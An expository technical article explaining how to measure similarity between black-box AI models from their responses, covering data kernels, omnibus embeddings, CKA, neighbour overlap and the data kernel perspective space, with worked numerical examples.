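# Measuring how similar black-box models are from their responses, using data kernels and response embeddings

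## Comparing models by their responses: the problem and the basic tools

Two AI models can be alike in their code, training data, weights, or responses. Response-based comparison is a family of statistical methods for measuring how alike models are in their responses. These methods send the same queries to every model in a collection and use the responses to compute a number for each pair of models. The number is smaller when the two models' responses are more alike.

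Most commercial AI models sit behind an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts a query and sends back a response. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) notes that developers increasingly offer no other access, which creates a need for methods that compare models by their responses. Auditors want to learn from responses alone whether a model was trained on sensitive data or works under hidden instructions. Benchmark builders hope to predict a new model's score without running the whole test, and people who trace a model's origin want to know which known models it resembles.

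### An anonymous model

Suppose a user has API access to several models, knows nothing about their weights or training data, and wants to find out which ones behave alike. Many developers faced a version of this question in August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, attributed the model to a third-party provider that had chosen to remain anonymous.

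The most careful attempt to identify Ox Alpha came from a developer who goes by unclecode. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reports that unclecode's tool sends nine probes to an API and compares the results with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on six of the nine. The six included all four probes that count tokens, the pieces into which a model cuts text before processing it. No other developer's best candidate matched more than two of those four. However, *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a rival analysis of the same tokenizer evidence that pointed to Microsoft. Unclecode also cautioned that "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", since one laboratory can run two different models on the same equipment.

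TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported a week after the launch that Ox Alpha was a new model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the first in its series to handle images and video natively. The probes had pointed to the right company but to a related model instead of the exact one, so the caution was justified.

Probes of this kind concern how a server handles a request more than what the model writes. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), lists similar output habits among developers' reasons for suspecting Z.ai, along with the tokenizer and the error messages. Response-based comparison tries to replace the impression of similar habits, the vaguest item on that list, with a number.

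### Equal scores and equal behaviour

Benchmark scores can't replace a comparison of responses, because models with similar scores can respond differently. According to Riley, Ox Alpha scored about the same as one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the full set of tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The two models come from different companies, and their similar scores are not evidence that they solve the same tasks or write similar code.

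Two models with the same score can fail on different questions. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If they miss the same 30 questions, they are both right or both wrong on all 100. If the second model's 30 errors are all on questions the first got right, they are both right or both wrong on only 40.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) counted how often pairs of models chose different options in existing answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Among models with accuracy above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16 to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32% of the GPQA questions. Random sampling cannot explain these disagreements, because the prompts were fixed and the models always gave their top answer. Yang and Wang interpret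 them as a systematic difference in how models represent and reason about information. The counts don't quite support that interpretation, because some of the disagreements may be near-ties. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the example of two nearly identical models whose top answers differ because one assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to a pair of options and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49.

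The pattern of a model's errors can matter more than their number. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of an adverse event, with a true regression effect of 1.0. Two simulated annotators labelled the records with almost equal accuracy, 93.6% and 93.8%. One missed events mostly among treated patients, giving an estimated effect of 0.37, and the other missed them mostly among untreated patients, giving 1.43. A third annotator was only 85% accurate, but its errors were purely random and the resulting estimate of 0.62 was closer to the truth than either. In a real trial of a literacy programme, eight language models regraded the pupils' essays. The estimated effect was positive with every model's grades, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with the original human grades.

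Scores also become less useful for telling models apart as they rise. Two models that both score 95% can differ in correctness on at most 10% of the questions, however differently they might respond to other prompts. Scoring also requires an answer key, which most of what people ask a model does not have, while responses can be compared with one another without one.

### Levels of access

How closely an investigator can compare two models depends on how much of them they can see. Access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is the fullest, because it lets the investigator run the model, retrain it and inspect every step of its computation. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input, and a developer could in principle share them without sharing the weights. Token probabilities reveal less. A language model writes one token at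 a time and gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return these probabilities along with the text. The most limited access is to the text alone.

The usual names for these levels are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but papers define grey-box differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count both activations and token probabilities as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys another company's model. Both papers agree that an investigator with black-box access has only the model's inputs and outputs. A black-box model is therefore one that a user can query but whose weights and activations the user cannot see. The main methods for comparing such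 models need only the text they produce.

Text responses let us compare any two models that accept the same query, even if the models have different numbers of layers and their weights don't correspond one to one. Goel and colleagues call the comparison of weights and activations representational similarity and the comparison of input-output behaviour functional similarity. They favour functional similarity partly because it works across architectures and through an API.

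Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can learn this way. Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, that the results depend on which inputs the evaluator chooses, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on just those cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, since responses are good evidence of how a model behaves on the queries someone asked but much weaker evidence about everything else.

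### From a response to a number

The first tool is a way to describe a model without referring to its internals. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a random map, which is a function *f* that takes a query *q* and returns a response *f*(*q*) that may differ each time. One of the paper's queries was "Was RA Fisher great?" This question has no correct answer, because Ronald Fisher was among the most influential statisticians and also an advocate of eugenics. Helm and colleagues repeated it until they had 100 valid responses from a model, then recorded the share of yes answers. That share describes the model's behaviour on this query better than any single response could.

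In the 2026 paper on classification, Helm and colleagues define a black-box model solely as a collection of response distributions, one for each possible query. Two sets of weights that have identical response distributions for every query therefore count as one model. One set of weights can also produce many models. For the Fisher experiment, the 2024 team made 550 models from a single copy of Meta's Llama 2 by placing a different sentence about Fisher before each model's queries. In this literature, "model" means everything between the query and the response, including any instructions or filters that the provider has added.

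**Temperature and replicates.** Much of the randomness comes from how a language model picks its next token. The model computes a score *z* for each candidate and draws one with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. At temperature zero, in the idealised setting of Helm and colleagues, each query has one fixed response, so asking once is enough.

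Users cannot always choose that setting. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and OpenAI's API rejects the temperature setting for many of its reasoning models, according to NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* documentation. The alternative is to send the same query *r* times and use the independent responses, called replicates, to estimate the distribution they come from.

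**Embeddings and cosine similarity.** Text responses can't be subtracted from one another, so an embedding function *g* turns each response into a vector, a list of *p* numbers. The function is usually a sentence-embedding model, a neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, and *p* is typically in the hundreds or thousands. For a small example, let *p* = 2, where the first number reflects praise for Fisher's statistics and the second reflects criticism of his eugenics. (The coordinates of real embeddings have no such labels.) Model A's response praises the statistics and gets the vector (1, 0). Model B's response praises them but adds a reservation, which gives (0.8, 0.6). Model C's response only criticizes the eugenics, which gives (0, 1).

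Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The three vectors here have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their inner product. It is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0 for A and C.

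**Kernels.** Cosine similarity is a kernel, which is a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two objects are and meets one condition: we must be able to assign a vector to every object so that *k*(*x*, *y*) is always the inner product of the two vectors. This rules out some plausible-looking scores. Suppose each object scores 1 with itself, A and B score 0.9, B and C score 0.9, and A and C score 0. No kernel gives these values, because the vectors for A and C would each have to be within 26 degrees of the vector for B, yet at right angles to each other.

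The restriction is useful because it means every kernel defines a distance. The squared distance between *x* and *y* is *k*(*x*, *x*) + *k*(*y*, *y*) − 2*k*(*x*, *y*), which for cosine similarity is 2 minus twice the similarity. The objects can be texts, probability distributions or whole models as well as vectors, as long as we can define a suitable *k*.

**A table of pairwise distances.** Applied to every pair, the formula gives a square table:

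| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.63 | 0 | 0.89 |
| C | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0 |

The table is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so *n* models yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate distances, which is 3 for three models and 4,950 for a hundred. With more than one query, each entry combines the differences over all queries. Helm and colleagues use such a table to build the data kernel perspective space, a map on which each model is a point.

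### Similar with respect to what

Every figure in the table depends on the query set, the embedding function and the distance. For example, if the only query had been "What is 17 times 23?", all three models might have responded "391", and every entry would then be zero. The same models can therefore be indistinguishable on one query set and far apart on another, with both measurements correct.

The embedding function determines which differences between responses count. A function that recorded only the length of a text would put A and C close together if both wrote two sentences, regardless of content. Sentence embeddings are far better, but they weren't designed for this comparison either. Later calculations cannot recover a difference that the embedding loses.

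The choice of distance matters even when the queries and the embedding stay fixed. Suppose model D responds like A half the time and like C the other half, so its average vector is (0.5, 0.5). Model E always declines to take sides, and each of its responses also has the vector (0.5, 0.5). The distance between the two models' averages is zero. But each response from D is 0.71 away from E's, which is further than A is from B, so a distance that compares the full distributions of responses would distinguish the two models.

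## The data kernel: comparing models by which inputs they treat as neighbours

The data kernel perspective space grew out of a method from *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels* (Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe, 2023). The method compares models through their own embeddings, the vectors that each model computes for its inputs. Anyone can extract these vectors from an open model, and embedding services return them through an API. The method doesn't work on chat models that return only text.

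Duderstadt and colleagues wanted a way to compare models when nobody knows in advance what to measure. A benchmark reveals only the differences its designers thought to score. The data kernel method identifies the individual inputs that two models represent differently, so a person can look through them for a pattern.

### From embeddings to a graph

The data kernel first compares the inputs with one another inside each model, because subtracting one model's embeddings from another's would be meaningless. The first coordinate in one model has no connection with the first coordinate in the other, and the two models may use different numbers of coordinates.

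Suppose a model embeds four encyclopaedia articles as vectors of length 1 in a plane. The article on oaks points at 0°, ferns at 20°, lions at 90° and tigers at 100°. Oak and fern are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are lion and tiger. A second model has fern at 60° and the other three articles at the same angles as before. Fern's nearest neighbour is now lion, 30° away, while the other articles keep the neighbours they had. In the second model's table, a 1 marks the nearest neighbour of the article in that row:

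| | Oak | Fern | Lion | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For *N* inputs, let *Y* be the matrix whose rows are the model's embeddings. Then *YY*ᵀ is the *N*-by-*N* table of inner products between inputs, and the data kernel is

*A* = TOPₖ(*YY*ᵀ),

where TOPₖ puts a 1 at the *k* largest entries of each row, skipping the diagonal, and a 0 everywhere else. The result describes a graph whose nodes are the inputs and whose edges lead from each input to its *k* nearest neighbours. Some edges run only one way. In the table above, fern is oak's nearest neighbour but oak is not fern's. Duderstadt and colleagues make each graph symmetric before comparing it with another.

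Rotating the whole embedding space leaves the data kernel unchanged. If we rotate the vectors for all four articles by 90°, every coordinate changes but the angles between the vectors stay the same. In general, a rotation multiplies *Y* by a matrix *R* with *RR*ᵀ equal to the identity, so (*YR*)(*YR*)ᵀ = *YRR*ᵀ*Y*ᵀ = *YY*ᵀ. Multiplying all the vectors by the same positive number doesn't change the data kernel either, because it preserves the order of the entries in each row.

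This property is useful because the orientation of an embedding space is largely an accident of training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a network's random starting weights favour no direction, training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a representation.

The graph discards information, since it records each input's neighbours but not how near they are. Duderstadt and colleagues accept this loss partly because earlier work had shown that one can estimate the underlying distances from a neighbour graph alone, given enough inputs.

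### Putting two graphs in the same coordinates

The simplest way to compare two data kernels is to count the edges they share, but many differences in their edges are trivial. If a collection holds 100 nearly interchangeable articles on oaks and *k* is 10, two models may link each article to different members of the group without differing in any important way. Duderstadt and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a noisy sample from an underlying set of probabilities and compare those probabilities.

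They model the noise with the random dot product graph, which *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs* (Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues, 2017) surveys. Each node *i* has an unseen vector *z*ᵢ, its latent position. An edge joins nodes *i* and *j* with probability equal to the inner product of *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, independently of all other edges. If oak is at (0.9, 0.1), fern at (0.8, 0.2) and lion at (0.1, 0.9), the probability of an edge is 0.74 between oak and fern and 0.18 between oak and lion. The 100 interchangeable articles would all share one latent position, so the differences between their edges would count as noise.

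To estimate the latent positions from an observed graph, we take the largest eigenvalues of *A* and multiply each corresponding eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each row of the resulting matrix *Ẑ* is the estimated position of one input. Athreya and colleagues summarize proofs that these estimates approach the true positions as the graph grows, but only up to a rotation, because rotating all the latent positions doesn't change any edge probability.

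Two graphs analysed separately may therefore end up with different orientations. One remedy, Procrustes alignment, searches for the rotation that brings the two sets of points closest together. Levin, Athreya and colleagues (2017), in *A Central Limit Theorem for an Omnibus Embedding*, developed an alternative and applied it to brain networks from MRI scans. They combine the two graphs into one omnibus matrix with 2*N* rows and 2*N* columns:

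| | Inputs in model 1 | Inputs in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in model 1 | *A*₁ | (*A*₁ + *A*₂)/2 |
| Inputs in model 2 | (*A*₁ + *A*₂)/2 | *A*₂ |

Because of the averaged blocks, a single decomposition of this matrix gives every input two positions, one for each model, in the same coordinates. Levin and colleagues prove that if both graphs come from the same latent positions, then with high probability every estimated position is within a constant times log(2*N*)/√*N* of the true one, again up to a rotation. An input's two positions then converge as *N* grows, so a large distance between them suggests that the models represent that input differently. In simulations, this method detected real differences better than tests that relied on Procrustes alignment.

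A nearest-neighbour graph fits this theory only approximately. The theory assumes independent edges, but before the symmetry step every row of a data kernel has exactly *k* ones, so an input can gain one neighbour only by losing another. A fixed model also produces the same graph every time it embeds the same inputs, so the randomness that the significance test depends on is a modelling assumption.

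### A test for each input

How large a distance counts as large? Duderstadt and colleagues answer this with a bootstrap, a simulation of the distances that noise alone would produce:

1. Estimate the latent positions from the first model's data kernel, *A*₁.
2. Draw a new random graph from those positions, align it with *A*₁ through an omnibus matrix, and record the distance between the two positions of each input.
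3. Repeat the second step many times, which gives each input its own distribution of distances under the assumption of no real difference.
4. Align *A*₁ with the second model's data kernel, *A*₂, in the same way, and see where each input's actual distance falls in its distribution.

The p-value for an input is the share of simulated distances that exceed the actual one. If 3 of 200 simulated distances are larger, the p-value is 0.015. The test produces a p-value for every input, so 10,000 inputs would yield about 500 values below 0.05 even if the models did not differ. A single small p-value therefore means little, and it is more useful to look for kinds of input where small values are concentrated.

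### Removing plants from the training data

Duderstadt and colleagues tried the test on a difference they had created. They trained two copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on DBPedia14, a collection of encyclopaedia texts with 40,000 training examples in each of 14 classes. The baseline model's training data included all the classes, while the other model's left out the plant articles. The researchers trimmed the baseline's data evenly across classes so that both models trained on the same number of tokens. The two models finished with comparable losses, so the missing class was hard to detect from the losses alone.

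The team then built data kernels for both models on 10,000 random articles from the evaluation set, with *k* = 64. As expected, p-values were lower for plant articles than for other classes. Articles about animals and natural places had also shifted relative to the remaining classes, even though they had stayed in the training data. Duderstadt and colleagues conclude that the baseline had used what it learned from plant articles to represent these related subjects.

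The second result has another possible explanation. An article's neighbours depend on where the other articles are, so an animal article can gain or lose plant neighbours even if its own embedding has not moved. In the earlier example, shifting fern to 85° would make it lion's nearest neighbour even though lion stayed at 90°. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real change in how the model represents animals.

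The two models also started from different random weights, which can rearrange neighbours even when the training data is the same. The bootstrap does not simulate this, and the experiment had no second baseline to measure the effect. But there is no obvious reason why different starting weights would affect plants more than companies or athletes, so the contrast between classes is better evidence than the p-values taken at face value.

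### A map of seven models

The same aligned positions give a distance between whole models. Duderstadt and colleagues subtract one model's matrix of positions from the other's and take the spectral norm of the difference, which is the most that the difference matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. This norm is larger when many inputs move in the same direction than when they move by the same amount in scattered directions. Classical multidimensional scaling then turns the table of distances into a map where each point is a model.

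To test the map, the team trained seven models on different mixtures of three DBPedia14 classes: educational institutions, artists and plants. Three models were trained on all 40,000 articles from one of these classes and none from the other two. Three were trained on half the articles from each of two classes, and the last on a third from each of the three. The rest of the training data came evenly from the other 11 classes. Plotted by their proportions of the three classes, the seven mixtures form a triangle with the single-class models at the corners, the half-and-half models on the edges and the even mixture in the centre. The map computed from the data kernels looked much like this triangle once the researchers had aligned the two.

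They also checked whether distance on the map tracked two measures of behaviour, using the model trained on all the educational institution articles as a landmark:

- **Classifier similarity.** They trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings to recognize the 14 classes, then correlated its predictions on unseen articles with those of the landmark's classifier.
- **Pseudo-perplexity.** This score measures how poorly a model predicts words that the tester has masked, so lower is better. They averaged it over 1,000 articles about educational institutions.

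Models closer to the landmark made more similar classifications and had lower pseudo-perplexity. In both cases, a straight-line fit on map distance explained more than 80% of the variation (*R*² > 0.8), and a rank correlation test gave p-values below 0.01.

The pseudo-perplexity result is limited evidence that nearby models behave alike, because the share of educational institution articles in the training data affects both how well a model predicts such articles and how close its mixture is to the landmark's. Any map that recovered the mixtures would therefore show this correlation. The classifier result covers all 14 classes and is stronger evidence, but it also comes from a handful of models trained with one recipe.

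Duderstadt and colleagues name the controlled setting as their main limitation, since it provides little evidence that the method works on models that differ in many ways at once. The other limitation is the amount of computation required. With 10,000 articles, the omnibus matrix has 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, and each bootstrap round requires a new decomposition. They estimate that the project emitted up to three metric tons of carbon dioxide, and they call for more efficient bootstrap methods.

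### Two simpler scores

Other researchers compare embeddings with a single score and no model of random graphs. Kornblith and colleagues introduced a widely used one, centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting the mean from each column of the two embedding matrices, its linear version is

CKA = ‖*Y*₁ᵀ*Y*₂‖² / (‖*Y*₁ᵀ*Y*₁‖ ‖*Y*₂ᵀ*Y*₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between the tables *Y*₁*Y*₁ᵀ and *Y*₂*Y*₂ᵀ, with each table read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and other kernels can replace the inner products in the tables.

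Like the data kernel, CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. It can change under other invertible linear transformations, such as stretching one coordinate more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations that have as many independent coordinates as there are inputs.

CKA uses the similarity of every pair of inputs, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred a score that looks only at neighbours, partly because it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds an orange and Bill Gates. Their mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

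overlap = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*S*₁(*i*) ∩ *S*₂(*i*)| / *k*,

where *S*₁(*i*) and *S*₂(*i*) are the sets of input *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in the two models. The example with four articles scores 0.75, because three of them have the same nearest neighbour in both models.

This overlap is the share of edges that two data kernels have in common before the symmetry step. It takes much less computation than the omnibus embedding, but every changed neighbour lowers it. If two models picked neighbours at random within the group of 100 interchangeable oak articles, their overlap would be about 0.10, even though the latent positions would be the same.

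There is no general standard for deciding which score is right. When Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 such measures, they had to define the correct answer separately for each of its six tests. In some tests, they train groups of models that should differ, such as one group on true labels and another on random labels, and check whether a measure separates the groups. The plant experiment uses the same approach.

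### Whether models' representations converge

The choice of score matters in the debate over whether AI models are growing alike. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks with different training goals, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To support it, they compared language models given 1,024 Wikipedia captions with vision models given the matching images. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher neighbour overlap with the vision models, but the overlap only reached 0.16 with *k* = 10, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

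CKA can be high even for unrelated models. If two models assign independent random vectors with *w* coordinates to *N* inputs, their expected CKA is roughly *w*/(*w* + *N*), or about 0.8 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*N* − 1), which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models tend to have wider embeddings, which raises their CKA. Larger models also have more layers, so researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers have more chances to find a high score.

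To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times and recompute the final score each time, including the search over layers. They set the result to zero if it doesn't exceed a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and otherwise rescale the excess so that a perfect match still scores 1. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that neighbour overlap doesn't constrain distances, so a rising overlap cannot by itself support the stronger claim that distances converge too.

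Even the weaker claim depends on how many inputs are available as neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept *k* at 10 but increased the pool from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million. The overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that took the same type of input kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger pool does not by itself explain the drop. When *k* was always 1% of the pool, the overlap between language and vision models stayed stable as the pool grew. Koepke and colleagues infer that these models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when reasoning benchmarks are used to measure their ability.

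*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimate of CKA can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample only some of the inputs and neurons. This problem matters more for brain recordings than for an AI model whose whole embedding is available. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and they recommend a related distance that does.

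The plant experiment compared two text models, the kind of pair for which neighbour overlap has held up best. It used 64 neighbours from a pool of 10,000 articles, or 0.64%, close to the 1% at which Koepke and colleagues measured broad categories. If the sample held about 700 articles per class, all of an article's neighbours could come from its own class. At this setting, the data kernel can reveal topics that two models organize differently, but detecting finer distinctions would require a smaller *k* or a larger pool of inputs.

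## From responses to a map of models: the data kernel perspective space

The data kernel requires each model's own embeddings, which a chat model behind an API doesn't return. *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt, Park and Priebe, 2024), a study of models that exchange messages, removed this requirement by passing every model's responses through the same embedding function. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) credits that paper with introducing the data kernel perspective space (DKPS).

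The shared embedding function also made the nearest-neighbour graph unnecessary, because all the vectors are now in the same coordinate system and we can subtract them directly. The method still has "data kernel" in its name, although it no longer uses the graph or the omnibus matrix.

The responses can also be images. In *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) mapped up to 100 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each version had a standing instruction to imitate a different artist, and the queries asked for pictures of up to 500 nouns. An image-embedding model turned each picture into 768 numbers. With all 500 nouns, the experiment described each version by 384,000 numbers, which the map reduced to two.

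### The algorithm

The user chooses *m* queries, a number of replicates *r*, an embedding function *g* that returns *p* numbers, and a number of map dimensions *d*. For *n* models, the version in Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, has these steps:

1. Send every query to every model *r* times and embed the responses. This takes *n* × *m* × *r* responses in total.
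2. For each model, average the *r* vectors for each query. The averages are the rows of the model's response matrix *X*ᵢ, which has *m* rows and *p* columns.
3. For each pair of models *i* and *h*, compute the mean discrepancy *D*ᵢₕ = ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ₕ‖ / √*m*. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.
4. Square every entry of the table *D*, then double-centre the result. That is, subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. Call the new table *G*.
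5. Find the *d* largest eigenvalues of *G* and multiply each corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1, by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the columns of an *n*-by-*d* matrix *Ψ*, whose row *i* is the position of model *i*.

Each position is an estimate of the model's perspective, because *r* responses give only an approximate average. The true perspective is the position we would get from the exact mean of every response distribution. Acharyya and colleagues prove in both papers that the estimates approach it under certain conditions.

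Double-centring turns squared distances into inner products. The squared distance between two vectors *x* and *y* is ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2⟨*x*, *y*⟩, where ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ is their inner product. In a table of squared distances, the first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so subtracting the row and column means removes both. After we multiply by −½, each entry is 1/*m* times the inner product of two models' response matrices, each measured from the average of the collection.

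Dividing by √*m* in step 3 makes the mean discrepancy the root mean square of the distances on the individual queries. Some papers divide by *m* instead, including the 2024 paper by Acharyya and colleagues, Helm and colleagues' paper on statistical inference, and *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026). For a fixed query set, the choice affects only the scale of the map. But if we included every query twice, dividing by *m* would shrink the distances by a factor of √2, while dividing by √*m* would leave them unchanged. Distances from papers that use different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

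### Three models and two queries

Suppose three models answer two queries, and the average embedded responses have two coordinates:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Model B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Model C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

A and B differ only on the second query, where the squared differences between coordinates add up to 2. Dividing by *m* = 2 gives a squared distance of 1. B and C differ only on the first query, so their squared distance is also 1. A and C differ on both queries, so their squared distance is 2.

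The row means of the table of squared distances are 1, 2/3 and 1, and the mean of the whole table is 8/9. The entry of *G* for A with itself is therefore −½ × (0 − 1 − 1 + 8/9) = 5/9. The full table is:

| *G* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/9 | −1/9 | −4/9 |
| B | −1/9 | 2/9 | −1/9 |
| C | −4/9 | −1/9 | 5/9 |

Its eigenvalues are 1, 1/3 and 0. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, 0, −1)/√2 and the one for 1/3 is (1, −2, 1)/√6. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue puts A at (0.71, 0.24), B at (0, −0.47) and C at (−0.71, 0.24).

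These points form a right triangle with legs AB and BC of length 1 and hypotenuse AC of length √2, so the map reproduces all three distances exactly. The first axis separates A from C, which disagree on both queries, and the second axis separates B from the other two.

### The kernel between models

We could have started from a kernel instead of a distance. Let

*k*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ₕ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ ⟨*x*ᵢⱼ, *x*ₕⱼ⟩,

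where *x*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s average embedded response to query *j*. This is a linear kernel, an ordinary inner product between response matrices apart from the factor 1/*m*. In the example, each model scores 1 with itself, A and B score 0.5, B and C score 0.5, and A and C score 0. Subtracting the row and column means from this table and adding back the overall mean gives exactly the table *G* above.

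The DKPS is therefore a form of kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most and uses them as axes. Kernel PCA does the same from a table of kernel values, without needing the points' coordinates. Williams (2002), in *On a Connection between Kernel PCA and Metric Multidimensional Scaling*, showed that kernel PCA amounts to classical multidimensional scaling of the distances that the kernel defines. With a linear kernel, it also gives the same result as ordinary PCA on the response matrices, each written out as one long vector. The kernel version takes much less computation when there are few models. For the 100 image generators, it needs the eigenvectors of a 100-by-100 table, while ordinary PCA on the covariance matrix would involve a table with 384,000 rows and columns.

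The word "kernel" still fits, but this kernel compares models, while the original data kernel compared inputs within one model.

On this reading, we can also modify the method by changing only the kernel. The sum above pairs each query only with itself. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) generalises the DKPS by also pairing different queries, with a weight that depends on their similarity. The resulting product kernel perspective space can compare models that answered different questions.

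Other variants change the distance, but not every distance corresponds to a kernel. If no set of vectors has the distances in the table, *G* can have negative eigenvalues, which have no real square roots from which to compute coordinates. In their paper on classification, Helm and colleagues avoid this by choosing a distance whose square is of negative type. This guarantees that vectors with exactly those distances exist, although they may need infinitely many coordinates.

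### Classical and raw-stress scaling

Steps 4 and 5 are classical multidimensional scaling, whose mathematics dates from the 1930s. A common alternative chooses the positions *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ that minimise the raw stress,

Σᵢ Σₕ (‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ₕ‖ − *D*ᵢₕ)².

The two methods agree when *d* dimensions are enough to reproduce every distance, because the raw stress can then reach zero. They differ when the map has too few dimensions. If we force the three models onto a line, both methods put B in the middle but space the models differently:

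| | AB | BC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual distance | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Classical scaling, *d* = 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Raw stress, *d* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

Classical scaling keeps AC exact and puts all the error into the other two distances. Minimizing raw stress spreads the error evenly across all three, which makes AC too large.

Williams cites a theorem that classical scaling of Euclidean distances never places two points further apart than they are. Of all projections onto *d* dimensions, it also loses the least total squared distance. The loss, summed over all pairs, is *n* times the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, which here is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Two models are therefore at least as far apart in the original table as they are on a classical map. Models that are close on the map may still differ in a dimension it leaves out, so it is worth checking the table before treating them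 as similar.

No formula gives the minimum of raw stress, so a computer has to search for it step by step. Acharyya and colleagues note that there can be several best solutions with different shapes. Suppose three models are all at distance 1 from one another and we want a one-dimensional map. Any of the three could go in the middle, and the stress would be the same. Classical scaling is also ambiguous in this case, because the two largest eigenvalues are equal, but such ties are unlikely with real responses.

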